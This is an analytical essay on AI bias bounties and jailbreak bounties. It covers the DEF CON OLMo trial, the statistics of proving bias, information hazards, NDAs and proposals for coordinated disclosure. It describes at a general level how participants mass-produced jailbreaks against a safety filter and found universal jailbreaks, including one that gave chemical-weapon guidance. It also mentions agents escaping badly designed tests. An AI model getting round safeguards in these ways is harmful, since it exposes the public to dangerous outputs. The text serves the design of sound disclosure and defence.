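Some members of Queer in AI, a group of LGBTQ researchers, had taken part in Twitter's contest and were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. They organised a workshop at a 2022 conference on fairness in computing to redesign bias bounties. Nine teams of about three to five people discussed what bounties get wrong, in two three-hour sessions. The workshop offered no prizes and tested no particular product, though later papers sometimes list it as a bias bounty. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Its co-authors include Yee and another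 member of the team that had run Twitter's contest.

Six teams worried about the risks of taking part. Someone who reports that a system exposed her sexuality may have to reveal it to the company, and people who search for abusive output have to read abuse aimed at themselves. Three teams thought bounties demand too much technical knowledge. All the participants were attending a technical conference, so people outside the field would presumably find it even harder to take part.

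One team asked whether employers should use algorithms in hiring at all. A bounty can reward a report that a hiring tool treats a group unfairly, but it has no category for the view that nobody should use the tool. Participants therefore wanted communities to have the power to veto a system.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties can't be an effective form of auditing unless the affected communities own them. Their evidence is fairly thin, since only two of the nine teams discussed who should own a bounty, and the participants had volunteered to attend a workshop critical of bounties. The workshop notes also show that members of one community can disagree about what counts as harm. For example, some queer people find it affirming to link their identity to an existing gender category, while others find such categories oppressive in themselves.

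### An open language model at DEF CON

Another trial, this time with a language model, took place at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an openly published model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate model meant to catch harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 participants sent in 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

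The organisers published a model card, a document stating what the model was for and how well it should perform, and deliberately made its claims too ambitious. A report had to identify a significant flaw, support it with evidence, and show that it contradicted the card. Participants were therefore testing whether the model did what the institute had promised, which is a narrower question than whether it was harmful.

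Most participants approached the task as security researchers would, sending single prompts that had got past the filter. The panel returned most reports at the first stage, usually because they showed one more example of a known weakness. To keep people interested, the panel introduced a $50 reward for a striking single prompt alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then found that they could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying for single ones. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel at first refused his single prompts, and again when it stopped paying for them, but he eventually learned to demonstrate general failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

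A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. OLMo's model card could be read as supporting that use, so the panel changed the card to exclude it. The change settled the report and may warn off careful users, but it does not stop OLMo from giving legal advice.

Even with a written standard, the panel had to make judgement calls. Some answers were harmful only if the user meant harm, and some depictions of religious figures are illegal in one country and celebrated in another. The panel was not independent of the developer, the Allen Institute, since its members came from the institute and an organisation that worked with it on OLMo's safety. Volunteers helped participants argue their side.

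Most reports concerned the filter, so the exercise provides more evidence about handling reports than about finding bias. The organisers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not show only the failures. But they gave participants no tool for labelling answers, for example as toxic or harmless, and McGregor and colleagues think such a tool would have been the most valuable addition. Someone claiming that a model insults one group more often than another has to label hundreds of answers.

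### From contests to reporting forms

Companies have mostly left bias bounties to others. People who worked on Twitter's contest started Bias Buccaneers, which had tentative commitments for at least two more bounties in 2023, according to OECD OPSI. The US Defense Department ran bias bounties on language models in 2024. The non-profit Humane Intelligence planned ten bounties within about a year and offered $10,000 in prizes for the first. Entrants had to build a model that predicted whether a prompt would produce a biased, false or misdirected answer. Organisers can score such predictions automatically, though someone must first decide which answers are biased.

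More recent work has focused on how to report harms rather than on paying bounties for them. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the systems' harm categories can't be mapped onto one another. Researchers consulted for the study also wanted severity ratings to separate harm to an individual from harm to society, which a single score cannot do. The large open bounties still seldom pay for reports of bias.

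### Why one answer rarely proves bias

A single event can support a report of a data leak, but it takes many decisions to show bias, because bias is a pattern across groups. If a hiring assistant rejects one qualified woman, the rejection may be an ordinary error that happens to men just as often. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare this with a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. They allow that a developer may find certain outputs unacceptable even once. A racial slur in a rejection letter would be an example.

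Suppose a researcher tests a hiring assistant on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It recommends 60 from A and 50 from B, a gap of ten percentage points. If the applicants are random samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.07,

or seven points. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which runs from about −4 to +24 points. The assistant might favour group A heavily, or it might slightly favour group B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher would need nearly 400 applicants from each group.

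She can do better by sending in each application twice and changing only the name, much as Kulynych altered faces. Suppose she does this with 100 applications and again gets 60 recommendations under A names and 50 under B names. Now she can also see which decisions changed. If 12 applications succeeded only under the A name and two only under the B name, the standard error falls to about 3.6 points. The gap is still 10 points, but the interval now runs from about 3 to 17, which makes the evidence good. The method detects only bias that the name triggers, so it would miss an assistant that marks down career breaks, which may be more common in one group.

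Bounties also make false findings of bias more likely, because they attract many testers and pay only those who find something. If 20 researchers each test a perfectly fair assistant at the 5% level, the chance that at least one of them finds a "significant" gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That person would report it in good faith. The company should repeat the test on new applications before it pays, and it would help to know how many people had tested the assistant and found nothing.

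### Two measures and two fixes

Now suppose that the gap is real and that the company has established which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and recommended | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 12 | 18 |
| All recommended | 60 | 50 |

Demographic parity, a common measure of fairness, requires the assistant to recommend the same share of each group. The assistant fails this test because it recommends 60% of one group and 50% of the other. Another measure, equal opportunity, requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of being recommended whatever their group. The assistant meets this requirement, since it recommends 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. It also recommends 30% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

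The company could achieve parity by recommending ten more people from group B. If four of them were qualified, the assistant would recommend 36 of the 40 qualified applicants in B, or 90%, against 80% in A, which would create the other kind of unfairness. An employer might even complain that the original assistant favoured group B, because only 64% of the people it recommended from B were qualified, compared with 80% from A.

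More data would not resolve this disagreement. Someone who thinks the counts of 60 and 40 qualified applicants reflect real differences in training will probably prefer equal opportunity. Someone who thinks that biased managers decided who counted as qualified, or that group B never had the same access to training, has good reason to prefer parity. So a researcher who shows that the gap exists has not yet shown that the company should close it.

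### Who should judge a report

If the company is the only judge, it decides which measure counts, and it has a stake in the result. A participant in the Queer in AI workshop observed that legal risk discourages companies from uncovering harms. Cattell and colleagues add that often only the vendor can verify a problem. For example, the vendor could tell a researcher that its confidential records of 50,000 applicants show no gap, and she could not check this.

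They propose that the company still make the first decision, but that rejected researchers be able to appeal to an independent panel. The panel could ask to see the company's data in confidence, which would also protect the company against a damning report based on a skewed sample. In security, Bugcrowd already has an appeals process and HackerOne offers mediation.

In a 2022 report based partly on interviews with people who run bounties, researchers at the Algorithmic Justice League found that bounty platforms' business models tend to make them favour the organisations that pay them, for example when deciding whether a bug report can become public. According to AIhub's summary, *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), the report calls for guaranteed public disclosure in some form, fair pay and a wider range of participants. It also says that a company needs a "digestive system", meaning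 people and procedures that can act on the bug reports it receives.

An independent panel is well suited to checking a sample or comparing a result with a published promise. It is less suited to choosing between parity and equal opportunity as the standard of fairness, and statisticians have no special authority over that choice. Cattell and colleagues want developers to settle as much as possible beforehand in the model card. One of their examples is a promise that an image generator will show people in particular careers at the demographic rates of the United States. A researcher can test that promise, and a panel can decide whether the company kept it.

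The weakness is that a company can avoid valid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues propose counting a use as covered once enough people rely on it, even if the card never mentioned it. That would stop a company from ignoring how people use its product, but someone would still have to choose the measure of fairness for the new use.

Participants in the Queer in AI workshop wanted the affected communities to make such choices, either through panels that assess a system before anyone builds it or through coalitions with researchers. One team would let technology companies provide tools but not govern. People who live with a harm probably know more about its severity than a company's triage staff do. But a hiring tool affects many communities with competing interests, and the disagreement over gender categories suggests that even members of the same community would not always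 agree. A mixed panel could at least publish its reasons and record dissent, which Twitter's point system did not allow.

### Can a company price and close such a report?

Developers can reply that a bounty needs a price for each finding and a point at which the company can close the matter, and that an open-ended claim about fairness has neither. OpenAI's demand for a discrete fix is one version of this argument. The hiring example supports it, because a company that paid for the first report and equalised its recommendations would have created the gap that a second researcher could report.

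The trials suggest that price is the smaller problem. Twitter fixed its total budget and ranked the entries, and the DEF CON panel paid flat rates, so neither had to put a dollar value on a bias. A company could also pay for the quality of the evidence, for instance with a fixed fee for a well-designed test that its own staff can repeat, and decide on the remedy in a separate process, so that payment wouldn't depend on the outcome.

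Closing a report is harder. The DEF CON panel could close reports by changing the model card, and Twitter was already abandoning the feature that people complained about. A company that wants to keep its product has to choose a standard of fairness, defend it and accept that some reporters will never agree. It also needs people qualified to judge the reports. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each of their 200 reports to a small peer review, and they had to consult legal experts on some of them. They suggest that an organisation unprepared to judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. The maker of a general chatbot could prohibit its use for hiring decisions, but a company that sells a hiring assistant could not.

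## The risk of spreading ways around safeguards

A company can usually publish a report of bias without helping anyone to cause harm. But it can't safely publish a working jailbreak for questions about pathogens, because the steps that let its engineers repeat the attack would let anyone else repeat it too. This is why some of the experts surveyed in 2024 worried that bounties might teach people to get around safeguards. The harm a programme could do this way depends on who learns about a flaw and, above all, on whether the company can fix it.

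### Four ways a bounty could do harm

Under the definition in Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), harmful true information is a hazard even if it has not yet spread but might still do so. A jailbreak report in a company's files is therefore a hazard, because it could leak. Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of hazard by what people share. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea is an idea hazard if a capable person could work out the details alone. Pointing to one especially dangerous possibility among many that are already public is an attention hazard, because it saves an attacker the search. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of the information.

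A bounty could do harm by training people who later misuse the skill. Rethink Priorities reports that HackerOne users repeatedly name learning new skills as a bigger motivation than money, and that fewer than 1% of accounts there have ever earned a cash prize. A programme may therefore teach far more people than it pays. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, said in an interview for the report that people very rarely learn ethical hacking and then turn to crime, and that criminal groups run their own training. His company sells bounties, and the report gives no figures to support his claim, but serious attackers plausibly don't depend on bounties to learn. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram already trains its members in jailbreaking.

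A reported method could also leak. The participant or an employee of the company or the bounty platform might share it, or an intruder might find it. The full text of a jailbreak would be a data hazard, but a skilled reader could reconstruct the method from a one-sentence summary.

A participant who gets past a biological safeguard may obtain a dangerous answer, even if the method never spreads. Tests of agents may also lead to harmful actions. Rethink Priorities worried that people looking for dangerous abilities would try them on real targets, for example by sending phishing emails to strangers, whereas professional evaluators work inside a closed virtual environment. It compared such tests to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Longpre and colleagues note that possessing a model-generated image of child sexual abuse, or submitting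 it as evidence, may be a crime, and that few reporting systems tell researchers what to do about it.

Finally, the list of questions may reveal what the company fears, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An attacker who saw ten questions written by a company's biologists would learn which steps they consider most important, and would still know this after the model was fixed. The list is also harder to keep secret than a jailbreak, because every participant receives it, whereas only the finder knows the jailbreak at first. If each of 400 participants independently had a 0.1% chance of passing the list on, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%.

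### What has to go wrong

The argument that a leaked jailbreak would make a bounty harmful depends on three premises: the programme creates knowledge that would not otherwise exist, that knowledge reaches someone who would misuse it, and the flaw is still unfixed at that point in the company's own model or another developer's.

Rice disputed the claim that a bounty creates new knowledge, arguing that well-resourced people with bad intentions will find any dangerous flaw anyway, so a bounty only makes it more likely that well-meaning people find it first. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term counterfactual possession for cases where the attacker would have acquired the knowledge even if nobody had published it. There is decent evidence that jailbreaks have been easy to find. According to Computer Weekly, UK AISI found a way past the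 safeguards of every system it tested. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

The objection gets weaker as safeguards improve. Computer Weekly also reports that the time UK AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models, and participants in Anthropic's bounties have spent far longer. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a publication most helps people who are able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Few people are in that position when a jailbreak takes minutes to find, but many more are when it takes a specialist 100 hours, so a leak would be more useful to them.

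Companies could also argue that another company's programme would soon find the same method. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of reasoning for scientific papers. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each can claim to add almost nothing even though together they add a great deal. The same applies to companies that run bounties.

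Whether the knowledge reaches someone who would misuse it is harder to assess. In restricted programmes, participants report only to the company and promise to keep quiet. But Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at the evaluation group ARC Evals, told Rethink Priorities that participants might share insights and techniques that others could use, and thought that people should examine the danger more seriously. The Rethink Priorities report presents both his concern and Rice's reassurance but has no data on how often bounty reports leak.

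A bounty's effect on the spread of jailbreaks also depends on what the finders would have done without it. Longpre and colleagues observe that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to confusing reporting channels. A bounty would reduce the spread of working methods if it persuaded some of these people to write to the company instead, even if a few reports leaked. But it could increase the spread if it drew in hundreds of people who had never tried a jailbreak.

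Bounties for AI differ most from those for software in whether a flaw would still be open when an attacker learned of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They dispute Google's claim that such repairs need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks on the basis of a few examples. Anthropic's results support them, since retraining a classifier on prompts from its 2024 bounty made later attacks much less likely to succeed. But those later attacks came from the same programme and were not aimed at the retrained classifier, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to it.

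A company must also choose to fix the flaw. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper complain that developers set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee any. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one case, told by the person who felt ignored, and xAI may have acted without telling him. But it shows that someone can report a flaw properly and still not know whether it has been fixed.

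The bigger gap is in getting reports to other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors, even those whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

### An illustrative model

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the three premises interact. Suppose a bounty participant has found and reported a jailbreak. Let *u* be the chance that a malicious actor finds the same flaw anyway, *f* the chance that the company fixes it before he can use it, and *l* the chance that the programme leaks it to him. Exposure is the chance that he ends up with a method that works.

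Without the programme, exposure is simply *u*. With the programme, the attacker gets nothing if the company fixes the flaw. If the company fails to fix it, which has a probability of 1 − *f*, he may find the flaw himself or, if he doesn't, receive it through a leak. Exposure is then

(1 − *f*)(*u* + (1 − *u*)*l*).

The table keeps *u* at 0.3 and varies the other two.

| Chance of a fix (*f*) | Chance of a leak (*l*) | Exposure without the programme | Exposure with it |
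|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.074 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.459 |

When the company is likely to fix the flaw, the programme cuts exposure to between a quarter and a third of what it was. When a fix is unlikely, the programme increases exposure, even with the smaller chance of a leak. Tripling the chance of a leak does fairly little harm in the first two rows, because most leaked methods no longer work. Fixing the flaw matters more than keeping it secret, because a fix also protects against attackers who find the flaw on their own.

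The programme reduces exposure whenever

*f* > (1 − *u*)*l* ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*)*l*).

With *u* at 0.3 and *l* at 0.1, the company's break-even chance of fixing the flaw is 19%. It would rise to 70% if a leak were certain. This helps explain why security researchers can publish software flaws after a repair without doing much damage.

The threshold is much higher for a flaw that attackers would probably never find. If *u* is only 0.02 and *l* is still 0.1, the company needs about an 83% chance of fixing the flaw. If it can reduce the chance of a leak to 0.01, it needs only about 33%. So a company with excellent safeguards should worry more about leaks than one whose chatbot is easy to jailbreak.

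The calculation changes again if an attacker can choose between companies. Suppose a second developer has an equally useful model with the same flaw, and nobody warns it. The attacker needs only one model that works, so with *u* at 0.3 and *l* at 0.1 his chance of success is 0.37 whatever the first company repairs, up from 0.3 without the programme. Now suppose the first company warns the second, and each independently has an 80% chance of fixing the flaw. The chance that at least one leaves it open is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so exposure falls to 0.36 × 0.37, or about 0.13. Even if telling a second company doubled the chance of a leak to 0.2, exposure would be only about 0.16, so on these numbers warning the other developer is well worth the extra risk.

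The model leaves out the skills that participants carry elsewhere, the dangerous answers they obtain during tests and anything the question list reveals, all of which could do harm even if the company fixed every flaw. It also treats a fix as complete, although a repaired classifier may still miss a variation on the same attack. These omissions make the bounty look safer than it is. But the model also leaves out what a company learns about undiscovered flaws from a report, which may be the main benefit of a bounty on classifiers.

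### How jailbreaks compare with other secrets

Shevlane and Dafoe reached a similar view of disclosure without a formula. They studied whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders, at a time when AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the delay in disclosing software flaws, which is often about one month.

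A month may be enough for software because a patch often takes only weeks to make, fully removes the flaw and reaches users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks with a system that has no master key. They also mention vaccine-resistant viruses, where publishing helps defenders less because no good defence exists. They conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

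Jailbreaks resemble both software flaws and master keys. A company that runs its model on its own servers can install a better classifier for all its users at once, just as it could fix a website. But it can seldom remove the underlying weakness completely, because the weakness comes from how the model works, as it does with locks that accept a master key. If the company has released the model for anyone to download, it can't repair those copies at all, so *f* for them is close to zero.

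Shevlane and Dafoe's caution applies more to publishing jailbreaks than to paying for private reports, because anyone can read a scientific paper, while a restricted bounty aims to inform only the people who can fix the problem. They recommend comparing options for what to disclose, to whom and when, instead of choosing between openness and silence. Under that approach, the safest way to handle a jailbreak that somebody has already found is probably to report it privately and fix it quickly. Whether a company should pay people to look for more is a separate question that depends on *u*, *f* and *l*.

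### Precautions and their limits

Vetting can keep out people with obvious bad intentions. Rethink Priorities proposed a strict version, in which about 20 participants would pass a background check covering criminal records and earlier leaks of confidential information, then work for a week at terminals in a controlled location. It estimated the cost at about $260,000 plus several months of staff time. Applicants to OpenAI's standing programme give their name, affiliation and experience, although OpenAI may check more before accepting anyone. Strict vetting lowers the chance of a leak and of training the wrong person, but it cannot identify someone who will become angry with the company later. It also reduces the number of participants, and so the variety of knowledge that makes a bounty useful.

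Harmless stand-in questions would deal with the other two hazards. A company could train a safeguard to block a harmless subject, such as cheesemaking, and pay for methods that get past it. A successful test would then produce no dangerous answer, and the list of questions would reveal nothing about weapons. But the method might still work on biology, so the company would have to keep it secret. The result might also fail to carry over, since a safeguard for cheese may be easier or harder to defeat than one for pathogens. In its 2024 test, Anthropic took a middle course, using questions on dangerous subjects that were not hazardous to share. Anthropic's current rules describe the questions as harmful and forbid participants to disclose them, so that programme relies on secrecy instead of stand-in questions.

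Delaying publication gives the company time to fix the flaw. Software embargoes usually last a few months, after which the researcher may publish. That deadline puts pressure on a slow company, but a researcher can hardly publish a dangerous jailbreak that still works. Without a deadline, the company can postpone both the repair and the publication indefinitely.

A company could instead publish the defence and withhold the attack, an option Shevlane and Dafoe raise for AI research in general. They add that defensive knowledge can sometimes help an attacker, who may learn how to avoid a detector from its design. A brief public statement that a jailbreak exists also carries some risk because, as Bostrom observes, just showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. For jailbreaks this risk seems small, since UK AISI has already said publicly that it could bypass every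 system it tested.

### The cost of non-disclosure agreements

The non-disclosure agreements for the biological bounties cover much more than jailbreaks. Anthropic's also covers classifier details, information about the models and the identities of other participants. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this wording, accept that an agreement prevents a real danger, but complain that these agreements last indefinitely and go further than safety requires.

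The most serious harm is to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model does not clearly have permission to warn the competitor. In the two-company calculation, failing to warn the competitor made an otherwise useful programme harmful. The company running the programme could pass on the warning itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use it, so that outsiders can tell whether reports reach the other companies.

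Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what companies say about their own safeguards. The company decides how serious a jailbreak is, often against unpublished criteria, and it has a reason to play down a report that would embarrass it. A participant who thinks the company misjudged her report can't show it to an independent expert. Cattell and colleagues point out that when users can reach a model only through a company's servers, nobody outside can reproduce its old behaviour once the company has changed it. If the company fixes a flaw without announcing it, a researcher later released from her agreement might be unable to show that the flaw existed.

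Rethink Priorities was more concerned about the loss of public warnings. One of its contacts, Akash Wasil, argued that the flaws people exposed in Microsoft's chatbot Sydney in 2023 had done very little harm and had led policymakers to consult AI safety researchers. If a bounty had paid those people to keep quiet, policymakers might have noticed the problems later. Rethink Priorities expected open contests to suppress fewer warnings than audits or red teaming, because most entrants would have no contract or personal ties to keep them quiet. This reasoning doesn't apply to the restricted programmes, where every participant signs a contract.

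OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest shows that results can go unpublished even when a contest is open to the public. OpenAI received 1,500 entries in 2022 and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits, but it had not released the entries when Rethink Priorities wrote about the contest in 2023. Rethink Priorities recommended that organisers publish entries by default and explain any decision to withhold one. It cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed examples of failures with the dangerous details blacked out.

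An overly broad agreement may even cause leaks. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation about its faults, especially with no certainty of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a potential participant in the GPT-5.5 bounty who called it "a lot to ask", and say that many people publish their jailbreaks on X instead. They describe the choice as permanent silence or open publication, which is somewhat overstated, since Anthropic also has a form through which people outside its bounty can report biological jailbreaks. But someone who wants to warn the company and later write about the work has few good options.

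Anthropic is much more open about jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks than about biological ones. It has an unpaid programme for the cyberattack jailbreaks and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an agreement, publish it once Anthropic has agreed the timing, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic set this up after the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference in openness, not the severity of the danger. Another possible reason is that a company that finds signs of a cyberattack can often limit the damage and restore its systems, whereas a biological attack may be impossible to undo. That would justify more secrecy about working biological jailbreaks, though not about how many Anthropic has received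 or how long it took to fix them.

### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would narrow non-disclosure agreements, which would still cover harmful outputs and complete prompts. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could notify governments and other affected developers at any time. This is a sensible compromise because it protects the part of a report that an attacker could use directly. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive jailbreaks from anyone suitably accredited, grade them by one published standard, warn all the affected companies at once and pay the finder from a common fund.

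The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has received reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between companies since 1988. Both of its proposers find jailbreaks and would gain from better pay and credit, so they have some interest in the outcome. But its central part, a single warning that reaches every affected company, would help in exactly the case where a private bounty does the most harm.

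Longpre and colleagues, who have built some of the tools for reporting AI flaws, compared 12 reporting systems. Only three allow anonymous reports, nine provide for public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations in some way. Only two of the forms ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although the people who sort reports consider this vital for deciding what to fix first. The group's 2025 work described AI reporting as fragmented and argued for a broad definition of a flaw that includes safety problems as well as security holes.

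FLARE-AI, developed by Longpre and colleagues, is an open-source form that turns one set of answers into a standard report. The reporter fills in between six and 30 fields. If she names a model, the software suggests sending the report to its developer and to relevant security agencies and public databases. She chooses who receives it, or can download it without sending it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while designing the form. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it can't make a company respond.

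Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would almost certainly have to store them, because it would hold shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. A break-in could expose every member's unrepaired flaws at once. The clearing house might still be worth the risk if it made repairs much faster, but it would need better security than an ordinary bounty platform. It could also delete the details needed to exploit a flaw once every affected company had fixed it.

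On 2 September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre published *From bugs to bypasses*, their advice on how far companies should copy ordinary software practice. They welcomed the bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They recommended that a company define the scope clearly, fix the weaknesses it can find itself before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, adds their warning that a company without mature security management may handle the reported bypasses badly.

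In the model, this advice mainly concerns *f*. A company that opens a bounty before it can process the reports pays people to create knowledge it can't use. The two agencies raised but did not answer the harder questions of how public such programmes should be and whether companies could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another.

Governments also offer more private testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have searched for flaws in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, and the companies gave the British institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A small group of officials can probably keep a secret better than hundreds of bounty participants, and their extra access may help them find flaws that outsiders would miss. They could also warn several developers at once. But they can't match the variety of a large group of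 participants, so private testing reduces the need for a bounty without removing it.

### Will bounties stay worthwhile as models improve?

Rethink Priorities concluded in 2023 that companies should try safety bounties, though it was unsure the benefits would continue to exceed the harms as models became more capable. It expected bounties to become less useful for finding new talent. It also thought the risk of accidents and the spread of harmful knowledge could eventually outweigh what a company learns, though it considered this unlikely, depending on how well companies secure their systems.

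The report described trials as fairly safe because organisers could stop at the first sign of trouble, but it did not yet recommend running bounties regularly on systems more powerful than those of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic now run them continuously on far more capable models. They may be right to do so, and the report's author later welcomed the growth of safety bounties, but a permanent programme needs more evidence to justify it than a trial does.

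Shevlane and Dafoe note that a larger potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure in either direction, so greater capability doesn't by itself turn a good bounty into a bad one. When a jailbreak could help someone make a worse weapon, a programme that cuts exposure from 0.3 to 0.074 becomes more valuable, and one that raises it to 0.459 becomes more dangerous. The leak argument therefore depends on whether companies can keep fixing what participants find, and on whether *l* falls as jailbreaks become harder for attackers to find on their own.

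Capability matters more directly for the hazards outside the model. A single answer from a more capable system may be dangerous even if only one participant sees it, and an agent that escapes from a badly designed test may do damage before anyone writes a report. Better fixes would not prevent either harm. For tests like these, a company could replace the open-ended search with harmless questions and closed environments, or leave the work to a few professional evaluators.

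Rethink Priorities recommended that organisers review every year whether testing had become more dangerous and how much access outsiders could safely have. These reviews would be far more informative if companies recorded how long each repair took, whether old jailbreaks worked again after an update, and how many reports leaked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the time to repair published for each model, along with the number and severity of jailbreaks. Attackers could learn little from those figures, and outsiders could use them to estimate *f* instead of inventing a value.

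## False reports, extortion and unfair treatment of researchers

A leaked jailbreak mainly harms people outside the programme, but a bounty can also harm the company and the researcher, because each has to trust strangers. The company invites attacks on its systems from people it may not be able to identify, and the researcher has to report what she found before she knows what the company will pay.

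### Extortion presented as a bounty claim

Companies receive invented reports, reports copied from other people, and messages from senders who claim to have found a serious flaw but want money before they give details. Asking for money first isn't always dishonest, since a company could read the details, repair the flaw and refuse to pay. But the company can't judge what the report is worth without the details. The request becomes extortion when the sender threatens to publish or misuse the flaw.

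The best-documented case is Uber's. In November 2016 two hackers told the company that they had copied its data and demanded a six-figure sum. They had records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber's bounty normally paid no more than $10,000, but the company paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through the programme. It also had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Uber did not tell the commission or the public about the new breach until November 2017, after its management had changed.

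Both hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In October 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and rejected his argument that the agreements had authorised the intrusion after the fact.

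Sullivan's case shows that a company can't turn a theft into research by calling the payment a bounty. The jury convicted him of concealment, so the case doesn't rule out paying more than the published maximum. A researcher can prove a flaw like Uber's with a few records, preferably her own, and has no reason to copy 57 million. The line is less clear for a jailbreak, because the finder has stolen nothing and may have broken only the terms of service. Threatening to publish the jailbreak unless the company pays could still be extortion, depending on the country's law.

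Insiders can also abuse a programme. HackerOne disclosed in July 2022 that one of its employees had read researchers' confidential reports and sent them to the affected companies under another name to collect rewards. Neither the companies nor the researchers could easily have protected themselves against this.

The best-known warning about scams in AI bounties is much weaker evidence, because it is one respondent's unsupported remark about contexts such as Brazil in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The Uber hackers came from the United States and Canada. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from 2026 that the project has handled well over 1,000 vulnerability reports, mostly from people it had never heard of. It doesn't know their age, employer or even continent. Most programmes that accept pseudonyms would have the same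 difficulty testing a claim about one country. The remark may be right, but it doesn't justify excluding Brazilian researchers, and scammers could get around such a ban by giving a different address.

### How researchers lose out

Researchers complain mostly about slow replies, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback, according to earlier studies that Piao and colleagues review. Some academics have also met hostility. In one AI case, a research team told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language systems and received little response. Most did not fix it at the time.

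Severity disputes are hard to avoid because the company that rates the flaw also pays for it, and standards change. Curl has raised the bar for its lowest severity class, so it now treats some reports as ordinary bugs that it would once have registered as vulnerabilities. Stenberg has a good reason, since many of these flaws would never affect a real user, but a researcher whose report falls just below the new bar still loses the credit. Companies can at least avoid changing the terms after someone has done the work. GitHub and Google applied their old rules to reports that arrived before their recent changes.

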